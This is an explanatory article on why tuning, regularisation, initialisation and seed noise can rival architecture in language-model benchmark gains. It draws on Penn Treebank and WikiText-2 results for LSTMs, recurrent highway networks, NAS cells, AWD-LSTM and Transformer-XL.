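# How tuning, initialisation and random seeds can rival architecture in language-model benchmark gains

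## What is being compared: architecture, hyperparameters and random seeds

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. Almost all current ones are neural networks, whose weights, the adjustable numbers in their calculations, get their values from training on example text. A network's architecture is its choice of layers and operations and the way they connect. Researchers regularly propose new architectures, and they usually argue for one by showing that it scores better than an older one on a benchmark, a fixed collection of text with an agreed way of measuring the result. But the score also depends on the training settings, on how long the researchers searched for good ones, and on chance. On small text benchmarks, these influences often change the score as much as the architecture does, and a reader can rarely separate their effects using a published table.

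### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

In *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their language-processing textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use a sentence that begins "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A good model gives "blue" or "clear" a fairly high probability as the next word and "refrigerator" a tiny one.

Training starts from random weights. At each position in the training text, the network computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the same book, that nobody has to label the data by hand because the text already contains the right answers.

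For a text of N tokens the loss is

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token N)],

where each p is the probability of that token given the text before it. A token is the unit a model works with: a whole word on the older benchmarks, usually a piece of a word today. The logarithm is the natural one, so the unit is the nat. A correct word with probability 1/2 adds 0.693 nats to the sum, and one with probability 1/100 adds 4.605.

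Researchers keep two sets of text out of training. They compare settings on the validation set and measure the final result on the test set. Jurafsky and Martin advise using the test set only once or a few times, since anyone who checks it after every change ends up tuning to it.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. A later draft of *N-gram Language Models* illustrates this with a language whose only words are red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has perplexity 3 on any text. A model that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has perplexity 1.89 on "red red red red blue". Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1, and uniform guessing gives a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats uniform guessing as the baseline that any useful model must beat. With a vocabulary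 of 10,000 words, that baseline corresponds to a loss of 9.21 nats.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so how much a one-point improvement lowers the loss depends on the starting perplexity. Going from 60 to 59 lowers the loss by about 0.017 nats, from 100 to 99 by only 0.010, and from 30 to 29 by 0.034. Older papers mostly report perplexity and newer ones mostly report loss, so readers have to convert between them to compare gains.

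Perplexity per token also depends on how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, does its cutting. Fewer, longer tokens mean a higher loss on each one. Bits per byte is the common remedy. *Byte Language Models* (2026) has the formula:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss in nats ÷ ln 2).

A loss of 2.0 nats per token equals 2.885 bits per token, or 0.72 bits per byte if the text averages four bytes per token. For models that predict single characters, the corresponding measure is bits per character, which is the loss in nats divided by ln 2, as in *Zoneout* (2016).

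Bits per byte is not fully independent of the tokenizer, although *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends it as such. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) scored untrained models that give every token the same probability. A neutral measure would score these models equally, but their scores differed. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects don't fully cancel. The untrained score is best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 on English web text, at 504 on Hindi and at 117,000 on Russian. Bits per byte is therefore good evidence about architecture only when both models share a tokenizer. Benchmarks that fix the vocabulary avoid the problem.

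### Penn Treebank and WikiText-2

Penn Treebank is a very small collection of English newspaper text that researchers have used to compare word-level language models since about 2010. *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers* (Inan, Khosravi and Socher, 2016) counts 923,000 training words, 73,000 validation words and 82,000 test words, while *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) gives 929,590 training tokens. The usual version has no capitals or punctuation and replaces every number with the letter N. A placeholder replaces any word outside the 10,000 most frequent, which affects 4.8% of tokens.

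Merity and colleagues thought Penn Treebank's text was too far from real language and built WikiText-2 from 720 well-rated Wikipedia articles, 600 of them for training. It has 2,088,628 training tokens and a vocabulary of 33,278. Perplexities on the two datasets can't be compared, since the texts and vocabularies differ. Despite the criticism, Penn Treebank is still in use, and *L2T-Hyena* (2025) tested a new model on it.

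With so little text, a network can overfit, meaning it memorises its training data instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. The standard networks on Penn Treebank in the mid-2010s were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time and store information in memory cells. A medium LSTM had about 10 million weights, ten for every training word, and training went over the same text dozens of times, which made overfitting easy. Measures that limit memorising are called regularisation.

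The best-known measure is dropout, which sets a random share of the network's activations (its internal values) to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014) showed how to use dropout in LSTMs by applying it only to the connections that do not carry memory from word to word. Without dropout, larger networks overfitted, so the best one had only 200 units per layer and reached a test perplexity of 114.5. With 50% dropout, a network with 650 units per layer reached 82.7, and with 65% dropout, one with 1,500 reached 78.4.

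In the experiments in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), the large LSTM did better than the medium one on Penn Treebank with dropout but worse without it, with a perplexity of about 128 against 121 (lower is better). A comparison of the two sizes at a single dropout rate would therefore mostly reflect the choice of rate.

Whether a dataset counts as small depends on the network. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained modern models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, about two hundred times the size of Penn Treebank. They used weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls weights toward zero. At the usual setting of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. When they tuned weight decay for each size, the best value for the larger models was 3.2, about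 thirty times the usual setting, and the larger model did better than the smaller one.

The advice reverses on very large collections, where training passes over the text only once. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 and got the best results with 0. This fits the history they describe, in which the usual rate fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and then to 0. A regularisation setting copied from another paper may therefore be too strong or too weak.

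### Four things that can change a score

A model's benchmark score depends on its hyperparameters as well as its architecture. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training and the network does not learn, such as the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment), the dropout rate and the weight decay. One complete set of values is a configuration, and the tuning budget is the number of configurations that researchers try before they report a model's best score.

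Activation functions are close to the border between architecture and hyperparameters. An activation function is the nonlinear step inside a layer. Without one, a stack of layers would be mathematically equivalent to a single layer. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, GELU is a smooth approximation of this, and SwiGLU multiplies two versions of the input together so that one acts as a gate on the other. The choice of function is strictly part of the architecture, since it determines which operations the network performs, but researchers can often change it in one line of code.

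A model's starting weights depend on the initialisation scheme, which is the rule for drawing them, and the initialisation draw, which is the particular set of numbers drawn for one run. The scheme is a design choice that can help everyone who adopts it, whereas a lucky draw helps only one run. Zaremba and colleagues drew starting weights uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 for their small network, but between −0.04 and 0.04 for their large one. Kim and colleagues shrink the variance of the starting weights as the network gets wider, because that worked better in their software than the alternative. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), a study of image-recognition networks, varies the scale of the starting weights separately from the seed.

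A run's random seed is the number that determines its initial weights, the order of its training data and which activations dropout removes. Training the same configuration with different seeds gives a spread of scores, whose standard deviation is called seed noise. Kim and colleagues measured it for a 300-million-weight model, with five runs for each condition. It was 0.0082 nats when both the initialisation and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initialisation did and 0.0072 when only the data order did. If the two effects were independent and additive, their combined standard deviation would be about 0.0105, so varying either one alone seems to produce most of the variation, though five runs give only a rough estimate. At a perplexity of 60, 0.0082 nats is about half a point. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports seed noise of only 0.0027 nats for a 50-million-weight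 model trained on 6 billion tokens.

Even a fixed seed does not guarantee a repeatable result. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order from run to run, which slightly changes the rounding. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, found that results varied almost as much from this effect alone as when the seed also changed.

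### How a reported gain comes about

A group invents a new architecture, works on it for months, tries many configurations and reports the best run. For the older model it takes a number from an earlier paper, produced with different code, less computing power and perhaps a few days of tuning. The two results therefore differ in more than architecture. This can happen without bad faith. Melis and colleagues suspect that the inventors of one newer recurrent network tuned it more heavily than its rivals, and call this almost unavoidable while a model is under development. When they heavily tuned both the older LSTM and the newer networks themselves, the LSTM performed better.

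Differences in evaluation code can change a model's score. Melis and colleagues feed the test text to the model as one continuous stream. Splitting it into 64 parallel streams, as in training, worsened perplexity by 0.3 with the same trained weights. A gain of 0.3 over a baseline score copied from another paper could come from this difference alone.

The best count of weak baselines comes from a neighbouring field, graph machine learning, which deals with networks of linked items such as molecules or citations. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method had a score significantly below one that another paper had already published for the same method. This percentage somewhat overstates the problem because a paper with many results needs only one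 such score to count, some of the paired results may come from different test procedures, and Ritzert treated any difference as significant where neither paper gave a standard deviation. But the gaps were often large. In 38.5% of cases, the better value closed at least half the distance to the best known result on that dataset.

*Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026) recommends marking copied numbers as copied, and copying them only when the data splits, input features and tuning match.

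### Standard deviation, standard error and p-value

Suppose two models each get five training runs on Penn Treebank, with a different seed every time. These test perplexities are invented:

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60.4 | 59.8 | 60.9 | 60.1 | 59.8 | 60.2 | 0.46 |
| New | 59.3 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 60.5 | 59.4 | 59.8 | 0.52 |

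The new model is better by 0.4 on average. But if its inventors report their best run, 59.3, and copy a published figure for the old model that happened to come from its third run, 60.9, the reported gain is 1.6.

The standard deviation describes how far a single run typically lands from the mean. To calculate it, you square each run's distance from the mean, add the squares, divide by the number of runs minus one, and take the square root. The invented spread is realistic, since Melis and colleagues put the variation between reruns at about 0.4 on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on WikiText-2, and treated a gap of 1.0 as statistically robust.

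The standard error estimates how far the mean is likely to be from its true value. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.21 for the old model and 0.23 for the new. Quadrupling the number of runs roughly halves the standard error but leaves the standard deviation about the same. The standard error of the gap between the two means is the square root of 0.21² + 0.23², or 0.31, so a gap of 0.4 is only 1.3 standard errors.

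The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this big if the two models were equivalent. One way to calculate it is to ignore which model produced each score and consider all 252 ways to divide the ten scores into two groups of five. Of these, 66 give a gap of at least 0.4 in either direction, so the p-value is 66/252, or 0.26. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. Ritzert used Welch's t-test, a standard formula for the same purpose, which gives 0.24.

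Five runs of each model are too few to tell whether a gap this small is real. A p-value of 0.26 does not mean a 26% chance that the models are equal, and it does not show that they are equal, a point that *Big Claims, Small Margins* also makes.

Error bars in papers often leave out the variation between training runs. The standard error of a validation loss usually comes from the spread of one trained model's losses over pieces of validation text, so it reflects only the choice of text. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, repeated training to measure the variation between runs and found it was about twice as large as the error bar that papers usually quote.

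## Dropout and tuning on Penn Treebank: LSTMs against newer recurrent networks

Between 2014 and 2016, the best published test perplexity for a single model on Penn Treebank fell from 78.4, for an LSTM, to 62.4, for a new recurrent network designed by a search program. In 2017, Melis and colleagues retrained the LSTM and two of its successors with the same automatic tuning procedure, and the LSTM beat both. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most language models, but the 2017 results are detailed enough to estimate the effects of many individual factors on perplexity.

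### Three recurrent cells

A recurrent network passes a state vector from each word to the next, and its cell is the calculation that combines this state with the new word. An LSTM cell takes the vector x for the current word, its own previous output h_prev and a memory vector c_prev, and computes

f, i, o = σ(W x + U h_prev + b), with a separate W, U and b for each of the three

j = tanh(W x + U h_prev + b), with a fourth set

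c = f ⊙ c_prev + i ⊙ j

h = o ⊙ tanh(c).

W, U and b are trained weights, σ maps every number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory stays, and its starting bias is a design choice that can affect results. The input gate i sets how much of the new candidate j enters the memory, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory the rest of the network receives.

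Zilly, Srivastava and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Highway Networks*, passed the state through several layers between one word and the next. In their network, the RHN, each layer computes

new s = t ⊙ tanh(R s + b) + (1 − t) ⊙ s,

where s is the state so far, R holds trained weights and t is a gate between 0 and 1. Wherever t is close to 0 the layer simply copies the state, which keeps deep stacks trainable. The word itself enters only at the first layer, and an RHN with one layer is close to a basic LSTM. With the total number of weights fixed, going from one layer to ten took test perplexity from 90.6 to 65.4.

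The authors credit depth alone for this, but they trained every depth with the same hyperparameters, then lowered the weight decay for the best ten-layer model, and that change produced the 65.4. The 90.6 also looks too high, because the medium LSTM of 2014, a similar network with fewer weights and less regularisation, reached 82.7. The shared hyperparameters therefore probably suited the deep models better than the shallow one.

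The third cell came from neural architecture search (NAS). In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a small network, the controller, to design cells as trees. At each node the controller picks addition or multiplication and one of four activation functions. Zoph and Le trained a language model with each proposed cell for 35 epochs (passes over the training text) and adjusted the controller so that cells with low validation perplexity became more likely. They let it propose 15,000 of about 6 × 10^16 possible cells. They then tuned the best cell with a grid search over learning rate, weight initialisation, dropout rates and the epoch at which the learning rate starts to fall. The cell reached a perplexity of 64.0 with 25 million weights and 62.4 with 54 million. The LSTM scores beside it in their Penn Treebank table came from earlier papers.

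### Where dropout can go

A recurrent network has four places for dropout: the word vectors going in, the connections between stacked layers, the output just before the prediction, and the recurrent state that passes from word to word. Dropout on the recurrent state can erase information the network needs to keep. If training zeroed a new random 25% of the memory at every word, a value that had to stay in one unit for 20 words would survive with probability 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Zaremba and colleagues therefore did not apply dropout to the recurrent connections. In their design, information in a network with L layers passes through dropout L + 1 times, however long the network stores it.

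Several later methods regularise the recurrent state too:

- Variational dropout, from *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, draws one random mask per sequence and uses it at every word. Zoph and Le list 75.2 for the large 2014 LSTM with this method, against 78.4 with the original one.
- Recurrent dropout, from *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss* (2016), zeroes some of the updates to the memory and leaves the stored values in place.
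- *Zoneout* makes random units keep their previous value for one step. Adding it to the large 2014 LSTM took perplexity from 78.4 to 77.4. As the only regulariser it gave uncompetitive results.

Melis, Blundell and colleagues (2018) argued in *Pushing the bounds of dropout* that the theory behind variational dropout works almost as well with a fresh mask at each word as with a single mask per sequence, which is supposed to be the method's defining feature. They found little difference in practice for LSTMs. A likely reason is that the masks are applied to the hidden state h, while the long-term information is in the cell state c.

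### The 2017 comparison

Melis and colleagues built all three cells into one codebase and gave each the same total number of weights, 10 million in one set of experiments and 24 million in another. For tuning they used Google Vizier, a program that treats training as a black box: a configuration goes in and a validation score comes out. Vizier fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the scores it has so far. For any untried configuration this model gives a predicted loss and an uncertainty. The program then runs the configurations with the highest expected improvement,

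expected improvement = average of max(0, best loss so far − predicted loss),

and refits the model. A configuration scores well on this measure if its predicted loss is low or if the prediction is very uncertain.

The search covered six hyperparameters: the learning rate, the weight decay, the dropout rates on input, state and output, and the share of the model's weights used for word vectors. Stacked LSTMs had a seventh, the dropout rate between layers. Tuning even these few hyperparameters took thousands of training runs, including about 1,500 for the four-layer LSTM with 24 million weights.

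These are the test perplexities on Penn Treebank, with the LSTM at its best depth:

| Cell | Earlier published scores (weights) | Tuned, 10M weights | Tuned, 24M weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 82.7 (20M), 78.4 (66M) | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 (23M) | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25M), 62.4 (54M) | 62.7 | 59.7 |

Each cell improved on its earlier score at similar or smaller size, but the LSTM gained by far the most. In the published scores, the LSTM trailed the RHN by 17.3 points and the larger NAS model by 20.3, but after tuning it led both.

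Melis and colleagues undercount the weights in the 2014 LSTMs, listing the medium model at 10 million and the large one at 24 million. Zoph and Le correctly list them at 20 million and 66 million. The medium model has two word tables of 10,000 × 650 weights, which hold 13.0 million in total, and two LSTM layers of 3.4 million each. That makes 19.8 million weights, or 21 for every training word. The tuned LSTM therefore reached 59.6 with about half the weights of the network that had scored 82.7.

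Comparing against the 82.7 also overstates the gain from tuning, because LSTMs had improved in the meantime. Inan and colleagues had reached a perplexity of 68.5 in 2016 with variational dropout, a modified loss, and shared input and output word embeddings.

### What changed besides the tuning

Melis and colleagues changed the network around the cells as well as the settings. Their models use a single table of word vectors for both reading and predicting words (shared or tied embeddings). With 10,000 words and 650 numbers per word, this saves 6.5 million weights. An optional down-projection layer shrinks the cell's output before the prediction step, so that a wide cell can work with short word vectors. Skip connections add the outputs of all layers together. They trained the models with a version of Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, whereas Zaremba and colleagues had used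 plain gradient descent.

To size some of these factors, they removed or swapped one at a time, on the best depth for each cell and size:

| Change to the model | LSTM, 10M | LSTM, 24M | RHN, 10M | RHN, 24M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| Separate word tables | 65.2 | 63.2 | 69.5 | 64.6 |
| No variational dropout | 61.2 | 64.5 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| Recurrent dropout instead | 60.6 | 62.9 | 63.0 | 61.0 |

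Using separate input and output embedding tables raised perplexity by 2.4 to 6.0 points, so the paper's summary of about 6 points for all models is too high for the larger ones. Removing variational dropout raised perplexity by only 1.6 points for the one-layer LSTM, but by 6.2 for the four-layer LSTM and by 8.2 or 9.5 for the RHN, depending on its size. The effect is largest for the RHN because it has no other dropout between its layers. The down-projection lowered perplexity by about 2 to 5 points on Penn Treebank in the shallow models that used it, and by 10 to 18 on WikiText-2, where long word vectors need more parameters because the vocabulary is larger.

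In nats the main gaps look like this:

| Comparison | Perplexities | Points | Nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM of 2014 against tuned 10M LSTM | 82.7, 59.6 | 23.1 | 0.328 |
| 24M RHN without and with variational dropout | 71.7, 62.2 | 9.5 | 0.142 |
| 24M LSTM without and with variational dropout | 64.5, 58.3 | 6.2 | 0.101 |
| 24M LSTM with separate and shared tables | 63.2, 58.3 | 4.9 | 0.081 |
| Tuned 24M RHN against tuned 24M LSTM | 62.2, 58.3 | 3.9 | 0.065 |
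| Tuned 24M NAS against tuned 24M LSTM | 59.7, 58.3 | 1.4 | 0.024 |

One kind of dropout made more difference to either network than the choice between the two cells. The effects in the table don't add up to the total gain because each depends on what else is in the model.

The WikiText-2 results give the cleanest measure of the effect of tuning alone. Melis and colleagues trained LSTMs on WikiText-2 using the configuration they had tuned on Penn Treebank, and got perplexities of 83.2 with 10 million weights and 76.3 with 24 million. Tuning the same networks on WikiText-2 itself lowered these to 69.1 and 65.9, improvements of 0.19 and 0.15 nats. According to Melis and colleagues, earlier WikiText-2 results had come from models tuned on Penn Treebank.

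### The rule of one perplexity point

A search through thousands of runs can pick a configuration that did well by luck. To check for this, the authors retrained their best configurations from scratch with other seeds. The reruns gave seed noise of 0.4 on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on WikiText-2, and the tuner's best validation result was about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. The choice of test text also adds error. The usual way to estimate this error is to resample independent pieces of data, which a continuous text does not provide. The authors instead used the gap between validation and test scores, which they found very stable, with a contribution of 0.12 to 0.3.

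Their rule that a gap of 1.0 is robust is based on these figures, so it applies to similar training on the same two datasets. If a single run has a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.57. A gap of 1.0 is then 1.8 standard deviations, a little short of the usual 5% threshold. The rule also applies to perplexities near 60, because one point is a larger difference in nats at lower perplexities.

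By this rule, the 24M LSTM's lead of 3.9 over the RHN is solid. The four-layer version's lead of 1.4 over the NAS cell also meets it, but the one-layer and two-layer LSTMs, at 59.5 and 59.6, only tie with the NAS cell's 59.7.

The smoothness of the search landscape also matters. For the four-layer LSTM, most configurations within 15–25% of each setting's range around the best one scored within 3.0 points of it. A grid with five values for each of six hyperparameters would need 5^6 = 15,625 runs to get that close (the paper prints 6^5, nearly 8,000), and 3.0 points is still more than many published gains. The paper attributes the small improvement of its tuned NAS cell over the cell's original score to the weakness of grid search.

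### Whether the setup favoured the LSTM

Melis and colleagues say they cannot rule out that their setup favours LSTMs, but they think the recurrent highway network (RHN) gained less mainly because its inventors had already tuned it heavily.

Some details of the design favour the LSTM. It was tested at depths of one, two and four layers, while the RHN was tested only at depth five, half the depth of its best published version. The NAS cell had a single layer on Penn Treebank, whereas Zoph and Le had used two. The RHN did better with recurrent dropout, reaching a perplexity of 61.0, than with the variational dropout used in the main results.

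The LSTM was also not quite standard, because its input gate was capped at 1 − f, which keeps the memory values between −1 and 1. With ordinary gates, the four-layer model scored 61.3, worse than the NAS cell and within 1.0 of the RHN. At 10 million weights, ordinary gates did better than capped ones (58.9 against 59.6), so the LSTM's lead at that size doesn't depend on the cap.

The paper describes the three cells as closely matched on all three of its datasets. That is a fair description of the results on Enwik8, a 100-million-character sample of Wikipedia where overfitting matters least. With 46 million weights, the LSTM and the RHN both scored 1.30 bits per character there, and NAS scored 1.33. The gaps were wider on WikiText-2, where the best LSTM reached a perplexity of 65.9, against 69.8 for NAS and 75.6 for the RHN. The experiment gives good evidence that the newer cells' published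 lead came from regularisation and tuning, but it is less certain that the LSTM is the better cell.

### AWD-LSTM

Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017) reached the same conclusion in the same summer with hardly any automatic tuning. In *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, they left the LSTM cell unchanged and concentrated on regularisation and the training algorithm. Their model, AWD-LSTM, has three layers and 24 million weights on Penn Treebank.

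Its main novelty is weight-dropping, which zeroes a random half of the recurrent weights (the U matrices in the LSTM equations), whereas ordinary dropout zeroes activations. The weights to drop are chosen once per training step, so the same connections stay off at every word. Because the weights are zeroed before the LSTM calculation starts, the method works with existing fast LSTM software.

The other change is to average the weights. Training starts with plain gradient descent. When the validation perplexity has not improved on its earlier best for several epochs, the program starts averaging the weights over all later steps and uses the average as the final model.

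AWD-LSTM reached 57.3 on Penn Treebank, against 58.3 for the tuned LSTM of Melis and colleagues. On WikiText-2 the two tied at 65.8 and 65.9, though AWD-LSTM used 33 million weights there. Merity and colleagues chose their settings by trial and error and used almost the same ones on both datasets. They also removed the components one at a time:

| Component removed | Test perplexity | Loss in nats |
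|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | – |
| Weight-dropping | 68.9 | 0.184 |
| Short word vectors | 65.6 | 0.135 |
| Weight averaging | 63.7 | 0.106 |
| Dropout of whole words | 62.7 | 0.090 |
| Weight decay | 61.0 | 0.063 |
| Penalties on large or fast-changing activations | 60.3 | 0.051 |
| Random sequence lengths | 58.9 | 0.028 |
| Final extra round of training | 58.8 | 0.026 |

Removing weight-dropping alone worsened the result by 11.6 points, about three times the gap between the tuned RHN and the tuned LSTM. These figures probably overstate what each component adds, because there is no sign that the other settings were retuned after each removal. The paper says that stronger regularisation might recover some of the performance lost with longer word vectors.

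### Designs that beat the tuned LSTM

Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom (2019), in *Mogrifier LSTM*, found a new cell that did win under equal tuning. In an ordinary LSTM the current word x and the previous output h_prev first meet inside the gates. In the Mogrifier they adjust each other beforehand, in alternating rounds:

new x = 2σ(Q h_prev) ⊙ x

new h_prev = 2σ(R x) ⊙ h_prev.

Q and R are trained matrices that differ in each round. Because of the factor 2, small starting weights leave both vectors almost unchanged. With zero rounds the cell is an ordinary LSTM. The tuner could choose zero rounds, but the best settings had five or six.

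The LSTM and the Mogrifier went through the same tuner, with two extra hyperparameters for the Mogrifier, and both had 24 million weights on Penn Treebank. The LSTM reached a perplexity of 54.6 and the Mogrifier 51.0, a gain of 3.6 points or 0.068 nats. On WikiText-2 the scores were 60.1 and 56.6. The Mogrifier also won on character-level text in English and Finnish. Trying different optimisers and adding normalisation layers, to test whether the Mogrifier was merely easier to train, left the gap the same. The multiplicative LSTM, an earlier design with a similar idea, did no better than the ordinary LSTM when tuned the same way.

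The LSTM baseline also improved, from 58.3 in 2017 to 54.6 in 2019, with the same number of weights and the same lead author. The 2019 training recipe included longer stretches of text, weight averaging and a tuned temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens the predicted probabilities. This 3.7-point gain is as big as the gain from the new Mogrifier cell, so comparing the Mogrifier with the 2017 LSTM would have doubled its apparent advantage.

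In the 2019 paper, reruns of the LSTM with its best configuration had a standard deviation of only 0.2, but on average they were 0.7 points worse than the best run of the search. In 2017 this bias had been about one standard deviation. It does little harm when the results being compared come from equally long searches, as they do here. But comparing a fresh rerun of one model with the best search result for another would add an error of most of a point to any real difference between them.

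Other groups left the cell unchanged and improved the output layer. The mixture of softmaxes predicts the next word by averaging several probability distributions. It takes AWD-LSTM from 57.3 to 54.4 in the results collected in *Improving Neural Language Models by Segmenting, Attending, and Predicting the Future* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2019). The gain held up when Herel and Mikolov repeated the training for *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling* (2023). They got 54.0 for that model and 52.4 for a related one, the best single model in their Penn Treebank collection.

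Further gains claimed for architecture search are harder to judge. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) reports a cell with a perplexity more than 6 points better than the NAS cell's published 62.4, so below 56.4, but Luo and colleagues list it at 58.6. The comparison also uses the published NAS score, although Melis and colleagues had already brought that cell to 59.7 with fewer than half the weights.

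### AutoDropout and the Transformer-XL baseline

By 2019 the main rival was the Transformer, which has no recurrent state and uses an operation called attention to let each position draw directly on earlier ones. Transformer-XL, a version that also keeps activations from the preceding stretch of text, had a published score of 54.5 on Penn Treebank. This was no better than the tuned LSTM in the Mogrifier paper, although that paper copied the Transformer-XL score and warned that the setups differed.

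Pham and Le (2021), in *AutoDropout*, kept Transformer-XL's architecture fixed and searched for better dropout patterns. Each pattern sets how many consecutive words a block of dropout covers, how many words it skips before the next block, and whether the words in a block share one mask. Different parts of a Transformer layer can have different patterns. As in NAS, a controller proposes candidates and learns from their validation scores. One trial took about 40 minutes on four Google TPU chips. In a separate check, the controller's first 512 patterns beat 512 random ones by more than 3 points of validation perplexity.

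The best dropout pattern improved test perplexity on Penn Treebank from 56.0 to 54.9, a gain of 0.020 nats. The same pattern also improved perplexity on WikiText-2 from 61.4 to 59.9, without a new search. In this pattern, the attention part uses something close to variational dropout, and the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, drops whole words.

The gain of 1.1 barely meets the one-point rule, and Pham and Le report no spread between seeds for these scores. The baseline is a bigger problem, because its published scores differ by 1.5 points, more than the gain. Pham and Le's Transformer-XL scored 56.0, the original paper reported 54.5, and Herel and Mikolov got 55.4 when they retrained it. The 54.9 with the new dropout is slightly worse than the original paper's score. Within one codebase the searched pattern did help, and its transfer to WikiText-2 makes luck a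 less likely explanation. But the baseline kept the usual variational dropout, while the new pattern was the best of a long search.

### What replaced Penn Treebank

In their 2019 paper, Melis and colleagues defended Penn Treebank despite its weaknesses. They argued that model size no longer limits performance on a small dataset, so scores reflect how well a design generalises, and that short training runs leave more computing power for controls. They also showed the limits of small-dataset results. On the larger Enwik8 dataset, Transformer-XL beat their models by about 0.09 bits per character at similar size, before any adaptation to the test text.

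Researchers moved to WikiText-103, which has a vocabulary of about 267,000 and 103 million training words, over a hundred times as many as Penn Treebank. Transformers led clearly there. Luo and colleagues list a recurrent-style network with 151 million weights at a perplexity of 33.0 and a Transformer-XL of the same size at 24.0. The difference is 0.32 nats, five times the 2017 gap between the tuned RHN and LSTM. The two results come from separate papers with separate tuning, but the only tuning effect this large on Penn Treebank was the total change since 2014.

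Of the three datasets Herel and Mikolov used in 2023, WikiText-103 needed a different set of models, because most of those from the smaller benchmarks had never been run on it. Finding good hyperparameters across so many codebases was too hard, so they trained only models with published hyperparameters. By 2025, even a study of training on limited data, by Kim and colleagues, used 200 million tokens, about twice the size of WikiText-103.

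## Weight initialisation in recurrent networks

In recurrent networks, a single starting value can determine whether a cell learns a task at all. Initialisation can have this effect even though it happens only once, before gradient descent changes the weights, whereas dropout and weight decay act on every training step.

### How signals fade over time

A plain recurrent network has no gates. It computes

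h = s(W h_prev + V x + b),

where s is the activation function, usually tanh. To learn that one word affects another 20 words later, training has to measure how a small change in the state at the first word would alter the prediction at the second. Each step in between multiplies that change by W and by the slope of s. For a single unit with weight w and a slope near 1, T steps multiply it by w^T. With w = 0.9, about 0.00003 of the change is left after 100 steps. With w = 1.1 it grows about 14,000-fold.

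Researchers can easily control gradient growth by capping the gradient's size. Fading is harder to deal with. Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) explain in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* that the gradient as a whole does not look small, because only the part that carries long-range information shrinks. The part from the last few words stays large, so the network learns short patterns and misses long ones.

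An LSTM's memory avoids the repeated multiplication by W. In c = f ⊙ c_prev + i ⊙ j, a change in the memory passes directly to the next step multiplied only by the forget gate f. Small random starting weights keep the gate's weighted inputs near zero, so it starts near σ(b), where b is its bias:

| Starting bias | Forget gate | Signal left after 20 steps | Steps until half is left |
|---|---|---|---|
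| 0 | 0.50 | 0.000001 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.002 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 14.3 |

The memory loses a share 1 − f at each step, where f is the forget gate's value, so its typical lifetime is 1/(1 − f) steps, which equals 1 + e^b for a gate bias of b. To hold information for T steps, the bias should start near ln T, or about 3 for 20 steps and 6 for 400. Training can raise the bias later, but the gradient that would raise it shrinks as it passes back through the same half-closed gate.

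### The forget-gate bias

Jozefowicz and colleagues wanted to know whether the LSTM was a good design or just the one that everybody used. Its main rival was the GRU, a simpler cell with no separate memory, which computes

h = z ⊙ h_prev + (1 − z) ⊙ candidate,

where the update gate z sets how much of the old state stays. Their search program kept a list of the 100 best cells so far, starting with these two. It either tried a listed cell with more hyperparameter settings or mutated one, for example by swapping an activation function or turning an addition into a multiplication. A new cell first had to memorise and repeat five symbols, and about 1,000 of 10,000 passed. The survivors went on to three tasks: adding and subtracting numbers with stray characters between the digits, predicting the next character in nested XML tags, and Penn Treebank. In all, the search covered 230,000 configurations.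 The three best cells all resembled the GRU, and none of them beat both the GRU and the LSTM under every condition.

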